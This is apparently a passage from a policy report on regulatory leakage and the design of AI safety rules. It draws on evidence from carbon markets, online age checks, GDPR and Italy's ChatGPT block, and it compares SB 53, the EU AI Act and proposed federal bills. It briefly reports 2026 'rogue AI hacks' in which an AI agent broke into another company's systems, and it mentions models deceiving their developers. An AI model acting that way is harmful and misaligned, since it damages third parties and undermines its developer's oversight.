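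California's carbon market produced a different result. From 2013 the state required industrial plants emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year to hold allowances, while most other states had no comparable rule for industry. In *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021) followed 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They separated companies that struggled to raise outside money from those that could raise it easily.

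The companies short of money cut emissions at their California plants by 33 per cent relative to their plants in other states. Part of that gap came from leakage, as emissions rose at the out-of-state plants used for comparison, so Bartram and colleagues also compared those plants with plants whose owners had none in California. Relative to that second group, emissions at the out-of-state plants rose by 29 per cent. Allowing for trends in each industry reduced the two figures to 28 and 18 per cent. Companies with easy access to money showed no significant change in California or elsewhere.

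The constrained companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent. Leakage within those companies was therefore above 100 per cent, meaning that their emissions rose more where the policy did not apply than they fell where it did.

Bartram and colleagues attribute the shift to limits on which projects a company can afford. A company that can borrow freely runs every plant that makes a profit, so a modest carbon cost in California doesn't change its plans. A company short of money has to choose between plants, and the same cost can make one in Nevada the better choice. For these companies, the extra cost was equivalent to a 9 per cent rise in their tax bills.

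Companies moved production mainly to plants that did similar work and had spare capacity. They moved more to nearby states and lightly regulated ones, and almost none to states with strict environmental rules. Emissions shifted because companies produced less in California and more elsewhere, not because their emissions per dollar of sales fell in California or rose in other states. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8 per cent over three years, while emissions at some of its biggest refineries in Louisiana and Texas rose by more than 10 per cent.

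Bartram and colleagues tested other explanations. California's economy was growing faster than the other states' after 2013, so companies were not simply following growth. Treating Texas or Louisiana as if they had introduced the policy produced no similar pattern. But the study covers only three years of the policy, and its figures are average percentage changes across plants, which don't give a total in tonnes. It also leaves out unlisted companies and any customers that Californian plants lost to competitors. So it establishes heavy leakage by a particular group of companies, but doesn't give a leakage rate for the policy as a whole.

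### Online services

Users of online services can move much faster than factories. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other large sites responded by blocking access in those states, while many competitors ignored the laws. Users could switch to those competitors or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else.

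In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) tracked these responses through Google searches, comparing each state with a synthetic control. They registered their methods in advance and reran the analysis with many combinations of reasonable choices, so that the result would not depend on any single one. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest non-compliant site had risen by 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs had increased.

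The 51 per cent fall and the 48 per cent rise have different bases, so they do not show that nearly everyone switched. Suppose the compliant site began with 100 searches and lost 51. If the other site also began with 100, it gained 48, and leakage to it was 94 per cent. If it began with 40, it gained about 19, and leakage was 38 per cent. Searches are also an imperfect guide to visits, since regular users can type in an address directly, and Google's figures do not separate children from adults.

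*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* avoids some of these problems by using the browsing records of a panel of about 550,000 people. States introduced their laws at different times, so the study could compare people in states that had restrictions with people in states that didn't. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to non-compliant sites, and only about 10 disappeared.

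The leakage rate was about 80 per cent, because 40 of the 50 restricted hours continued in another form. The first 50 hours are not leakage, since the laws never changed them. A state that could force the remaining sites to comply would bring those hours under the rule and close off one of the two ways around it, but it would still have to deal with VPNs. The 80 per cent covers the whole panel, and the rate for children, whom the laws were meant to protect, could be higher or lower.

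The hours that leaked may also have become more harmful. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, points out that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, drove many apps off the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The store sells the same apps in many countries, so the study had no clean comparison group, and other changes in those years may account for some of the losses.

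The study measures exit but provides little evidence about leakage. The GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, so an app maker could not escape it by moving its office. An app that closed also stopped collecting data. Its users may have switched to an app that followed the law, switched to one that broke it, or not replaced it. The main loss that Janssen and her co-authors identified was the useful apps that nobody went on to build.

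The one case here that involves an AI product is OpenAI's month-long block on ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Google searches for ways round the block rose significantly compared with a synthetic control, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They also compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

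The drop in output is the less reliable result. A later study of more than 36,000 programmers by the same researchers found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither study counted how many former ChatGPT users bypassed the block, so neither gives a leakage rate. But they suggest that many people can bypass a national block within days.

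### Why some rules leaked more than others

| Rule | Readiest way out | Who or what the rule missed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British capital requirements | Borrowing from a foreign branch | Foreign branches | About a third of the cut in lending reappeared |
| EU carbon market, early years | Buying from or building foreign factories | Producers outside Europe | No leakage found in most studies |
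| California carbon market | Using a company's own idle plants | Plants in other states | Some companies' total emissions rose by up to 21% |
| Age checks on adult sites | VPNs and other sites | Sites that ignored the laws | About 80% of restricted hours continued |
| GDPR | Closing the app | Few apps used in Europe | A third of apps left; leakage not measured |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | VPNs and Tor | Users who hid their location | More use of workarounds; leakage not measured |

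Leakage was highest where an alternative already existed and was easy to use. A VPN takes minutes to install, and foreign bank branches were already lending in the same city, though they still had to assess each new borrower. A new steelworks, by contrast, takes years to build, and European studies that looked for factory relocations mostly found none. Kuusi and Wang cite a study of Italian manufacturers in which the carbon market had little effect on the number of new foreign sites but a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries. As in California, production moved mainly through channels that companies had already set up.

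The effect of compliance costs depended on what a company could afford. California's allowances changed the behaviour of companies short of money but had no detectable effect on richer ones. Similarly, the owner of an app that earned almost nothing might close it rather than rewrite how it handled data.

Enforcement determined how useful each alternative was. The GDPR applied based on where users were, so companies could not avoid it by moving abroad. American states could not make every foreign website comply, so users could switch to the ones that didn't.

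Some of the differences may also come from how long people take to respond. Users of adult sites adapt quickly, so the study of those sites could capture most of the response. A factory's owner may respond to a carbon price only when the old plant wears out, perhaps 20 years later. When leaving requires new buildings, low leakage in a rule's first few years is therefore weaker evidence that it will stay low.

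### What this means for AI developers

Training a frontier model, like heavy industry, needs expensive sites that few places can supply, which is a reason to expect low leakage at first. But a steelworks may last for decades, while most of a developer's computing capacity could be in new data centres within a couple of years. The European evidence is therefore reassuring over a much shorter period for AI.

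Large developers also resemble the international banks. They have offices and subsidiaries in several countries, and can assign a project to whichever one faces the lightest rules. Google, for example, does AI research in both London and California. Moving work between existing teams is much easier than relocating a company, and a regulator watching for a change of headquarters would miss such a move.

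The Californian companies moved production to plants with spare capacity. Frontier developers usually have no idle chips, so they have less room to do this in the short run. The finding about money may apply better to AI. A developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars could absorb the cost of testing, while a start-up with a year's cash might shift its work elsewhere to avoid it. If so, most of the leakage would come from smaller developers, although they may cause less of the risk. A long delay could still lead a rich developer to move its work, because money can't fully make up for falling behind a competitor.

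A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a company emits it, so h is 1 for carbon. But AI development could become more dangerous by moving, for example if the new site had weaker protection against model theft, or safer if the new government enforced its own rules well. A regulator therefore has to estimate h for AI separately, and none of the studies of banks or carbon helps with that.

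### What this means for AI users

AI users, especially individuals, look more like visitors to adult websites. They can hide their location, switch to a foreign service or download an open-weight model, often for free. If a rule blocked an ordinary chatbot feature that dozens of other services offered, leakage near 80 per cent would not be surprising.

Business customers have more reason to stay within the rules. A hospital would not normally use a VPN to reach a banned service, because it answers to auditors and insurers and could lose its licence. But it could lawfully switch to an exempt model, as British companies did when they borrowed from branches of foreign banks. The bank study may therefore be a better guide to business use. Its figure of about a third came from a market where switching took some effort.

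Substitutes for AI also vary in quality from task to task. One loan is much like another, but an open-weight model that handles simple programming well may fail at a harder task. Leakage should be high for tasks that open-weight models already do and low for those that only the best closed models can do. It would rise for each capability as open-weight models caught up, typically within months, so a single leakage rate for "AI use" would soon be out of date.

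People who switch to an outside model may also have more harmful aims than people who give up. Someone casually curious about hacking may stop when a chatbot refuses, while a committed criminal looks for another model. The activity that leaks would then be more harmful on average than the activity that stopped, even if the outside model were no worse. Weak safeguards on the outside model would raise h further.

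For the most serious harms, even the formula 1 − Lh can overstate a rule's benefit, because it assumes that harm adds up unit by unit. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of using AI to cause a disaster, and one disaster is as bad as several. The chance of at least one is 89 per cent. A rule stops all ten from using regulated models, but four switch to other models, so leakage is 40 per cent. The chance of a disaster is now 59 per cent. The rule has cut the number of dangerous groups by 60 per cent but the risk by only a third. This problem doesn't arise with carbon, because one factory that escapes the rules makes only a small difference to the climate.

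### Collecting the evidence for an AI rule

None of these studies gives a leakage rate for an AI safety rule, and the Italian block was a privacy measure that removed a whole product. A regulator that used one of the figures above would be guessing which case AI resembles. It would do better to plan a measurement before its rule takes effect, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline afterwards.

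The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are not very promising for measuring how much harm moves elsewhere. Differences in their timing could in principle provide comparisons, but the laws apply to models that people use in every state. And if a law does not reduce any risky activity, none will move elsewhere because of it.

The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems offers a better opportunity to measure this. The Commission could use the extra time to record which models employers, banks and hospitals use, where the suppliers are based, and how often the systems cause harm. It could collect the same information from similar organisations outside the EU. Once the duties applied, it could see how much use had moved to exempt models and whether those models caused harm more or less often.

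Misuse by individuals would be harder to track, because a model running on someone's own computer leaves no record with a supplier. Download counts show interest in a model but not what people do with it. A regulator could combine them with incident reports and police records of the tools that criminals used. If the regulator could see only half of the outside activity, a measured leakage rate of 30 per cent would mean a true rate of 60 per cent. It would therefore need to publish the measured rate with an estimate of what it had missed.

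## Choosing what to require, and of whom

The developer in the earlier example will accept rules that cost it up to 5 in total. A regulator can treat that slack as a budget and spend it on the requirements that remove the most risk. Suppose it can choose from four measures, with illustrative costs and benefits:

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Risk removed | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
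| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The best choice is B and C, which use the whole budget and remove 27 units of risk. D removes more than any other single measure, but no other measure fits in the budget alongside it. A removes the most risk per unit of budget, but a regulator who chose measures by that ratio would take A and B, remove 22 units of risk, and have 2 units of budget left, too few for C. Ranking by this ratio works well when there are many small measures but less well when a few large ones fill the budget.

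With one more unit of slack, the regulator could require A, B and C together, which would remove 37 units. A government might therefore gain by paying a small part of the developer's costs.

The figures for risk removed should allow for leakage. If half the harm that C prevents came back through unregulated models, C would remove only 7.5 units, and A and B would become the best pair. Adding the figures is also accurate only if each measure works independently. Two tests that find the same flaws remove less risk together than the sum of their figures. An audit may achieve little unless the developer has a safety plan to check.

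### What common requirements cost

Developers publish little about what safety rules cost them, but the costs can partly be inferred from what developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them, so the duty to publish one probably added little to their costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on such frameworks in state legislation from California to Michigan. Legislators who feared driving companies away would probably converge on a requirement that adds so little cost.

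Incident reports also take little effort to write. They can reduce risk at other companies, which learn about a flaw before it hurts them. The lawsuit or lost customers that may follow a report probably cost a developer more than writing it does, which gives the developer a reason to interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

Outside audits cost more, but the largest developers seem willing to accept them. In October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI told Governor Newsom that they supported safety auditors working inside leading AI companies, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic suggested that companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly, so that auditors would depend less on the companies they check. Fifty auditors at an illustrative $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. That is less than 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, but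 half the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million a year.

Security standards vary greatly in cost. Keeping ordinary criminals away from a model's weights is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, which may require isolated computers and tight limits on which staff can use them. Those limits slow research. But the other requirements depend on security, because a thief who copies a model can run it without following any rules. Security requirements should also cause little leakage, since customers barely notice them.

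The main cost of approval before release is delay. If a new model would raise annual revenue of $65 billion by a tenth, each month of waiting would cost about $540 million, more than 20 times the annual cost of those 50 auditors.

How long developers wait depends on the evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release constrains developers only as far as CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and the agency can assess only 20. After a year, it must either hold back the other ten or approve them without a proper assessment. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry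 built from scratch.

This rough evidence suggests that incident reports and protection against theft offer the most benefit for their cost, followed by outside audits. Requiring approval before release is the most expensive option, but it can stop a dangerous release, which a report or a published plan cannot do on its own. A regulator could require approval only for models that show a dangerous capability in an initial test, and promise developers a decision within a few weeks.

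Developers' own proposals also suggest that the power to block a model is the hardest part for them to accept. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders against risky models. Under Anthropic's proposal, such an order could stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

### What current rules require

California's SB 53 mostly requires the cheaper items on this list. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. They must also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns.

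The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic. If large developers obey SB 53, fear of the fine is unlikely to be the main reason.

New York's law is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* reports that Illinois's law is the first in the country to require third-party audits, and that only a few companies may currently meet the laws' revenue and computing thresholds. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. California has passed a law to certify independent AI auditors, but the state has until January 2029 to get the full registry running, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

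The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Three proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended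 actions of their models, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

| Rule | Main requirements | Ways out that remain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, report before release, incident reports | Training below the computing threshold |
| New York's law | Similar, with faster incident reports | Training below the computing threshold |
| Illinois's law | Similar, with outside audits | Training below the computing threshold |
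| EU AI Act | Documentation; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | Smaller models, the research exemption, withholding a model from Europe |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models | Staying outside its definition of a frontier developer |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Internal use, if the duty applies only to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capability growth | Moving fast before most measures start, 18 months after enactment |

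Customers can get round all seven to some extent by downloading a foreign open-weight model.

The relevant cost of a rule is what it adds to present practice. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases, so it may use up less slack than a licensing system normally would. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A law requiring the same audits would add little to developers' costs but would be harder for them to avoid.

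Definitions can leave large gaps. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. When it passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Developers can also keep training below a compute threshold more easily than they can hide what a model can do. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends combining compute thresholds with other tools, such as capability tests and tiered requirements.

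Revenue thresholds create another gap. An early draft of the federal bill covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would exclude a research company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell yet. State laws use a revenue test only for the heavier duties they place on large developers.

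According to the same comparison, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers could therefore fall outside the definition. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models.

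Supporters of transparency laws see them as a way to learn what stricter rules should contain. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose their practices and letting the state check them. Singer and colleagues still want the state to strengthen its evaluators, collect better information on incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

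Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check every developer. They argue that companies that write their own frameworks can choose promises that place no burden on them.

The two sides differ mainly over how much time there is. A reporting law can give warning with little burden if minor incidents reliably come before disasters, but the evidence may arrive too late if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. The 2026 hacks support the first view in one respect, because they gave a warning without a catastrophe. But California's reporting law did not capture the attack by OpenAI's models, which supports the second view.

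### Different terms for different developers

A regulator could stretch its budget by giving some developers easier terms, such as longer deadlines or free testing. The developers most likely to leave are often the wrong ones to help, though they may seem the natural choice.

Suppose free testing would cut one developer's chance of leaving from 60 to 58 per cent and another's from 20 to 5 per cent. If both departures would do the same damage, the government should help the second developer, because testing reduces its chance of leaving by more. If the first developer's departure would do ten times as much damage, the government should help the first, because a 2-point reduction there would prevent more expected damage than a 15-point reduction for the second. The government should divide its help so that the last pound spent on each developer prevents the same expected damage.

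Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, derived this rule and applied it to the free emission allowances in Europe's carbon market. The allowances gave a firm a reason to stay because it lost them if it closed its plant. The EU chose which industries to favour by their carbon costs and exposure to trade, without evidence that either predicted relocation.

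To get such evidence, the researchers telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Britain in 2009. They asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production abroad or close. Interviewers scored each answer from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10 per cent of production or jobs. Managers did not know that interviewers were scoring their answers, which reduced their incentive to exaggerate, and interviewers knew nothing about the firm beyond its contact details. The average score was 1.87.

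Most managers also said their answer would not change if the firm received free allowances for 80 per cent of its emissions. The best policy therefore gave those firms no free allowances and concentrated them on the minority whose decisions would change.

Under the EU's plan for free emissions allowances from 2013 to 2020, expected job losses from relocation equalled 6.9 per cent of employment at the firms covered. Redistributing the same number of allowances would have reduced that to 2.9 per cent. Alternatively, the EU could have kept expected job losses at 6.9 per cent while giving away allowances for only 1.6 per cent of emissions, instead of 52.3 per cent.

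The study's main figures differ between versions. In one working paper, Martin, Muûls and colleagues estimated that overcompensation was about €6.7 billion a year and that efficient allocation would cut total job risk by two-thirds. In the published article (2014), they refer to "substantial overcompensation" and a cut of more than half, which fits the fall from 6.9 to 2.9 per cent.

These results rest on managers' predictions, and the researchers had to assume what probability each score represented, taking 3 to mean a 10 per cent chance of relocation and 4 to mean 55 per cent. But the scores do seem to measure something real, because employment did relatively worse in higher-scoring industries when energy prices at home rose compared with those abroad.

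A government usually can't interview every firm and trust the answers, especially once firms know that money depends on what they say. Martin and colleagues therefore tested formulas that used only facts a government could observe. One based on a firm's past emissions and number of employees achieved 58 per cent of the possible reduction in job risk. It did not reduce the risk of carbon leakage, so the best formula depends on whether the government wants to protect jobs or prevent leakage. Exposure to trade, the basis for most of the EU's exemptions, did not predict vulnerability.

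An AI regulator could ask developers for similar information in confidence, including what they would do if the state paid for testing. Free testing would probably matter most to start-ups that are short of cash. The regulator should be more careful about relaxing the safety standard itself. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and customers may move to whichever developer faces the lighter rule. Paying for a small developer's audit, or giving it longer to prepare the paperwork, helps it without lowering the standard.

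### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule aimed at the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses, such as medical screening, can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. A cautious regulator might start with such a rule because these companies are often easier to reach than foreign frontier developers.

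In their model, a developer builds some safety into a general-purpose model, and a downstream company then adds more. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Let d be the safety that the developer builds in and s the safety of the final product. In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, they earn:

- developer: s/2 − d²
- downstream company: s/2 − (s − d)²

Each company's costs rise faster as it does more of the work. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns 0.1875.

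Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to reach at least 0.4. Products already exceed that level, but the developer now knows that the downstream company must reach it even without help. The developer therefore stops investing in safety and earns 0.2. The downstream company does all the safety work, stops at the legal minimum and earns 0.04.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream company earns |
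|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Developer minimum of 0.5, downstream minimum of 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. A higher minimum makes the product safer but still leaves most of the work to the downstream company. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies share the revenue, some weak downstream rule reduces safety.

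The last row of the table shows a stricter pair of rules that doubles safety and leaves both companies better off. The companies could not reach this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had built in 0.5, the downstream company would do best by adding only 0.25, which would raise its own earnings to 0.3125 and cut the developer's to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it does not invest. Rules for both companies solve this problem by requiring each to do its part. The rules also increase slack, since both companies now gain from staying under them.

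The gains depend on customers paying for safety. If customers don't value it, or if most of the harm falls on other people, a rule that makes AI safer may cost both companies money. The model also assumes severe, reliable penalties. In simulations that added a second quality, the product's performance, safety still fell when a weak rule applied mainly to the downstream company, and both companies still gained when the rules were roughly balanced.

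If Britain alone regulated the hospitals and banks that use AI, a global developer would be unlikely to cut its safety work, because Britain accounts for too little of its revenue. The developer would be more likely to do so if many countries adopted the same weak rule for users and didn't regulate developers. The EU partly avoids this problem by also placing duties on developers of general-purpose models.

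### Thresholds for openness

Exemptions can also change what developers build. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not models that pose systemic risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer responds when a regulator sets a minimum level of openness for such an exemption. Openness runs from 0 (outsiders have no access) to 1 (everything is public and free to use). A developer that falls short faces a penalty, which could be the cost of the duties it would otherwise have avoided.

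Suppose that opening a model completely would cost its developer 10 in lost fees and other expenses, net of any savings and gains in reputation, and that partial openness costs proportionately less. The penalty for falling short of the threshold is 6. If the threshold is 0.5, meeting it costs 5, so the developer opens the model exactly that far. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.8, meeting it costs 8, so the developer does better by keeping the model closed and paying the penalty, and the stricter definition results in a less open model.

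In this simplified version, the developer opens its model only if

penalty ≥ threshold × cost of full openness.

A threshold of 0.8 therefore needs a penalty of at least 8, but raising both the threshold and the penalty can drive the developer away. If releasing a closed model would earn the developer only 5.5 before any penalty, it would lose money whether it paid 6 or opened the model at a cost of 8, so it would withdraw.

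Qiu and colleagues found that the effect of a rule that pushes developers to open their models depends on how good the model is before others adapt it. The developer of a weak model may gain from the rule, because other companies then improve the model and increase the revenue they share with the developer. The developer of a strong model has more fees to lose, so it takes a larger penalty to change its decision, and the rule then mostly transfers money from it to the companies that build on its work.

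Their analysis generally treats openness as a benefit and leaves out safety risks. If a model can help people attack computer networks, a regulator may want its weights kept private, because nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Exempting open-weight models from a safety review gives a developer a reason to publish its weights whenever the review would cost more than the fees it would lose by publishing. A safety exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer releases it.

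### Signs that a rule is too strict or too weak

A regulator will misjudge some of these costs, so it needs a way to recognize its mistakes. Departures and delayed releases are the clearest signs that a rule is too strict, but they don't prove it, because even the best rule may drive out the developer least tolerant of strict rules. When a company leaves, the regulator should check whether the company's harmful activity continued elsewhere and whether its customers found a safer supplier.

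Activity bunched just below a threshold is an earlier sign. Suppose developers usually release about four models a year in each of two size ranges, just below and just above the threshold. If they release seven below it and one above it after the rule takes effect, about three models have probably moved from the upper range to the lower. With so few models, chance could produce a similar pattern, so the regulator should also ask developers why they chose those sizes. If the regulator raised the threshold, developers would bunch below the new one. A capability test, or duties that increase gradually with size, would give them less reason to stay just below a threshold.

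A rule may be too weak if everyone complies without changing anything, a problem that also arises with treaties. The regulator can compare developers' practices before and after the rule took effect by asking which tests they added, which flaws those tests found, and whether any release changed as a result. It can also compare the incident reports it receives from developers with incidents reported by victims, researchers and the press. If serious incidents keep appearing in the news but not in developers' reports, the rule's definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are hiding incidents.

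A law can be valuable even if every developer complies with it. Developers that already publish safety frameworks might abandon them when competition intensifies, and a law can prevent that, though its effect wouldn't be visible until then. SB 53 may be partly serving this purpose, but other evidence suggests that its requirements could be considerably stricter before the largest developers would leave. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for stronger requirements.

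The best time to tighten a rule is when slack has grown or a useful measure has become cheaper. Slack may grow when another jurisdiction adopts similar rules or open-weight models fall further behind. In the example at the start of this section, better tools might cut the cost of measure C from 3 to 2, which would bring the total cost of A, B and C to 5. The regulator could then require all three and remove 37 units of risk instead of 27, without asking the developer to bear any more.

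Regular reviews help a regulator notice such changes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether SB 53's definitions need updating. A regulator can announce stricter requirements in advance and pause if developers start to leave or cluster just below a threshold. Small steps suit requirements such as audits, which can begin with a few models while more auditors train, but they work less well against a severe and immediate danger. If tests show that a model could help a novice cause mass casualties, a regulator that tightens its rule a little each year may act too late, and losing a developer could be less harmful than the delay.

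## Making it costlier to leave or more valuable to stay

Besides fitting its requirements to a developer's slack, a regulator can change the developer's alternatives. A developer will stay as long as a rule costs it no more than V − W + m (the value of staying, minus the value of leaving, plus the cost of moving), which is 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 in the earlier example. A government contract worth 2 to developers that comply would raise this limit to 7, as would cutting the value of leaving from 6 to 4.

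A benefit has this effect only if the developer loses it by leaving. A research grant that a company could keep after moving abroad adds as much to W as to V, so the limit stays at 5.

Benefits can also help enforce a rule. When inspectors caught one cheat in ten and wrongly fined one honest developer in twenty, no fine could enforce a rule costing 3. Suppose the government adds a benefit worth 2, which a developer forfeits whenever inspectors fault it, and sets the fine at 68, so a faulted developer loses 70 in total. With the benefit, staying is worth 12 before subtracting the cost of the rule and any penalties. On average an honest developer gets 12 − 3 − 3.5 = 5.5 and a cheat gets 12 − 7 = 5. Leaving is still worth 5, so the developer stays and obeys.

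### Rewards for complying

Access to customers is usually the largest reward a government can offer, and it costs the government little. A small country can increase the reward by persuading other countries to accept its tests. If passing the British tests also let a developer sell in Canada and Japan, the developer would have a reason to take them even if the British market alone were not worth the trouble.

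Public bodies can make a loophole less attractive by refusing to buy untested models. Kestrel's cheapest way to avoid the British testing law was to offer a smaller, exempt model, which would cost it £50 million a year, against £30 million for complying. Suppose £20 million of its £100 million British profit comes from public bodies, and they stop buying untested models. With the exempt model, Kestrel would lose that £20 million and 40 per cent of the other £80 million. Including the £10 million needed to build it, the exempt model would now cost Kestrel £62 million, and its slack would rise from £20 million to £32 million.

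Offering protection from lawsuits is riskier. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay £5 million a year in damages and a careless one £50 million. A law that shielded both once they passed a set of tests would be worth ten times as much to the careless one. It would also give both less reason to look for dangers that the tests miss, unless it covered only the kinds of harm that the tests measure.

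Help with security has fewer drawbacks. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a company can't easily find out. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model also makes the public safer, even if its developer would have stayed without the help. Subsidised computing time would appeal most to start-ups, which are short of cash and chips. A government should probably provide it a few months at a time, because a company could otherwise use it to train a model and then leave with the weights.

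### Duties on customers

When a rule applies to sales, a developer can't escape it by moving abroad, as Kestrel found, but customers can still switch to a foreign model. A government can respond by placing duties on the organisations that use AI. If a hospital must show that any model it uses has passed the tests, it no longer saves much by switching to an untested foreign one.

Few hospitals could pay £2 million to test a model they had downloaded, but a hosting company with 500 hospital customers could spread the cost at £4,000 each. A duty to test would therefore push hospitals towards hosted models, which a regulator can also inspect more easily. It would not stop a criminal from using the same model at home.

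### Inspecting ships that fly lax flags

Shipowners have long been able to choose their regulator, because a ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign owners and may compete for them with low costs and light rules.

Port-state control limits what an owner gains from this choice. When a foreign ship calls at a port, local inspectors can check it against international standards for safety, pollution and working conditions. They can detain it until the owner fixes serious faults, and ban the worst ships from their ports. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that inspectors in a group of mostly European countries and Canada carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them. They detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans.

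The group also publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states, based on three years of ship detentions. A ship can qualify for lighter inspection only if its flag state is on the white list and has undergone an international audit.

| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | White | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
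| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Grey | 245 | 19 | 7.8% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

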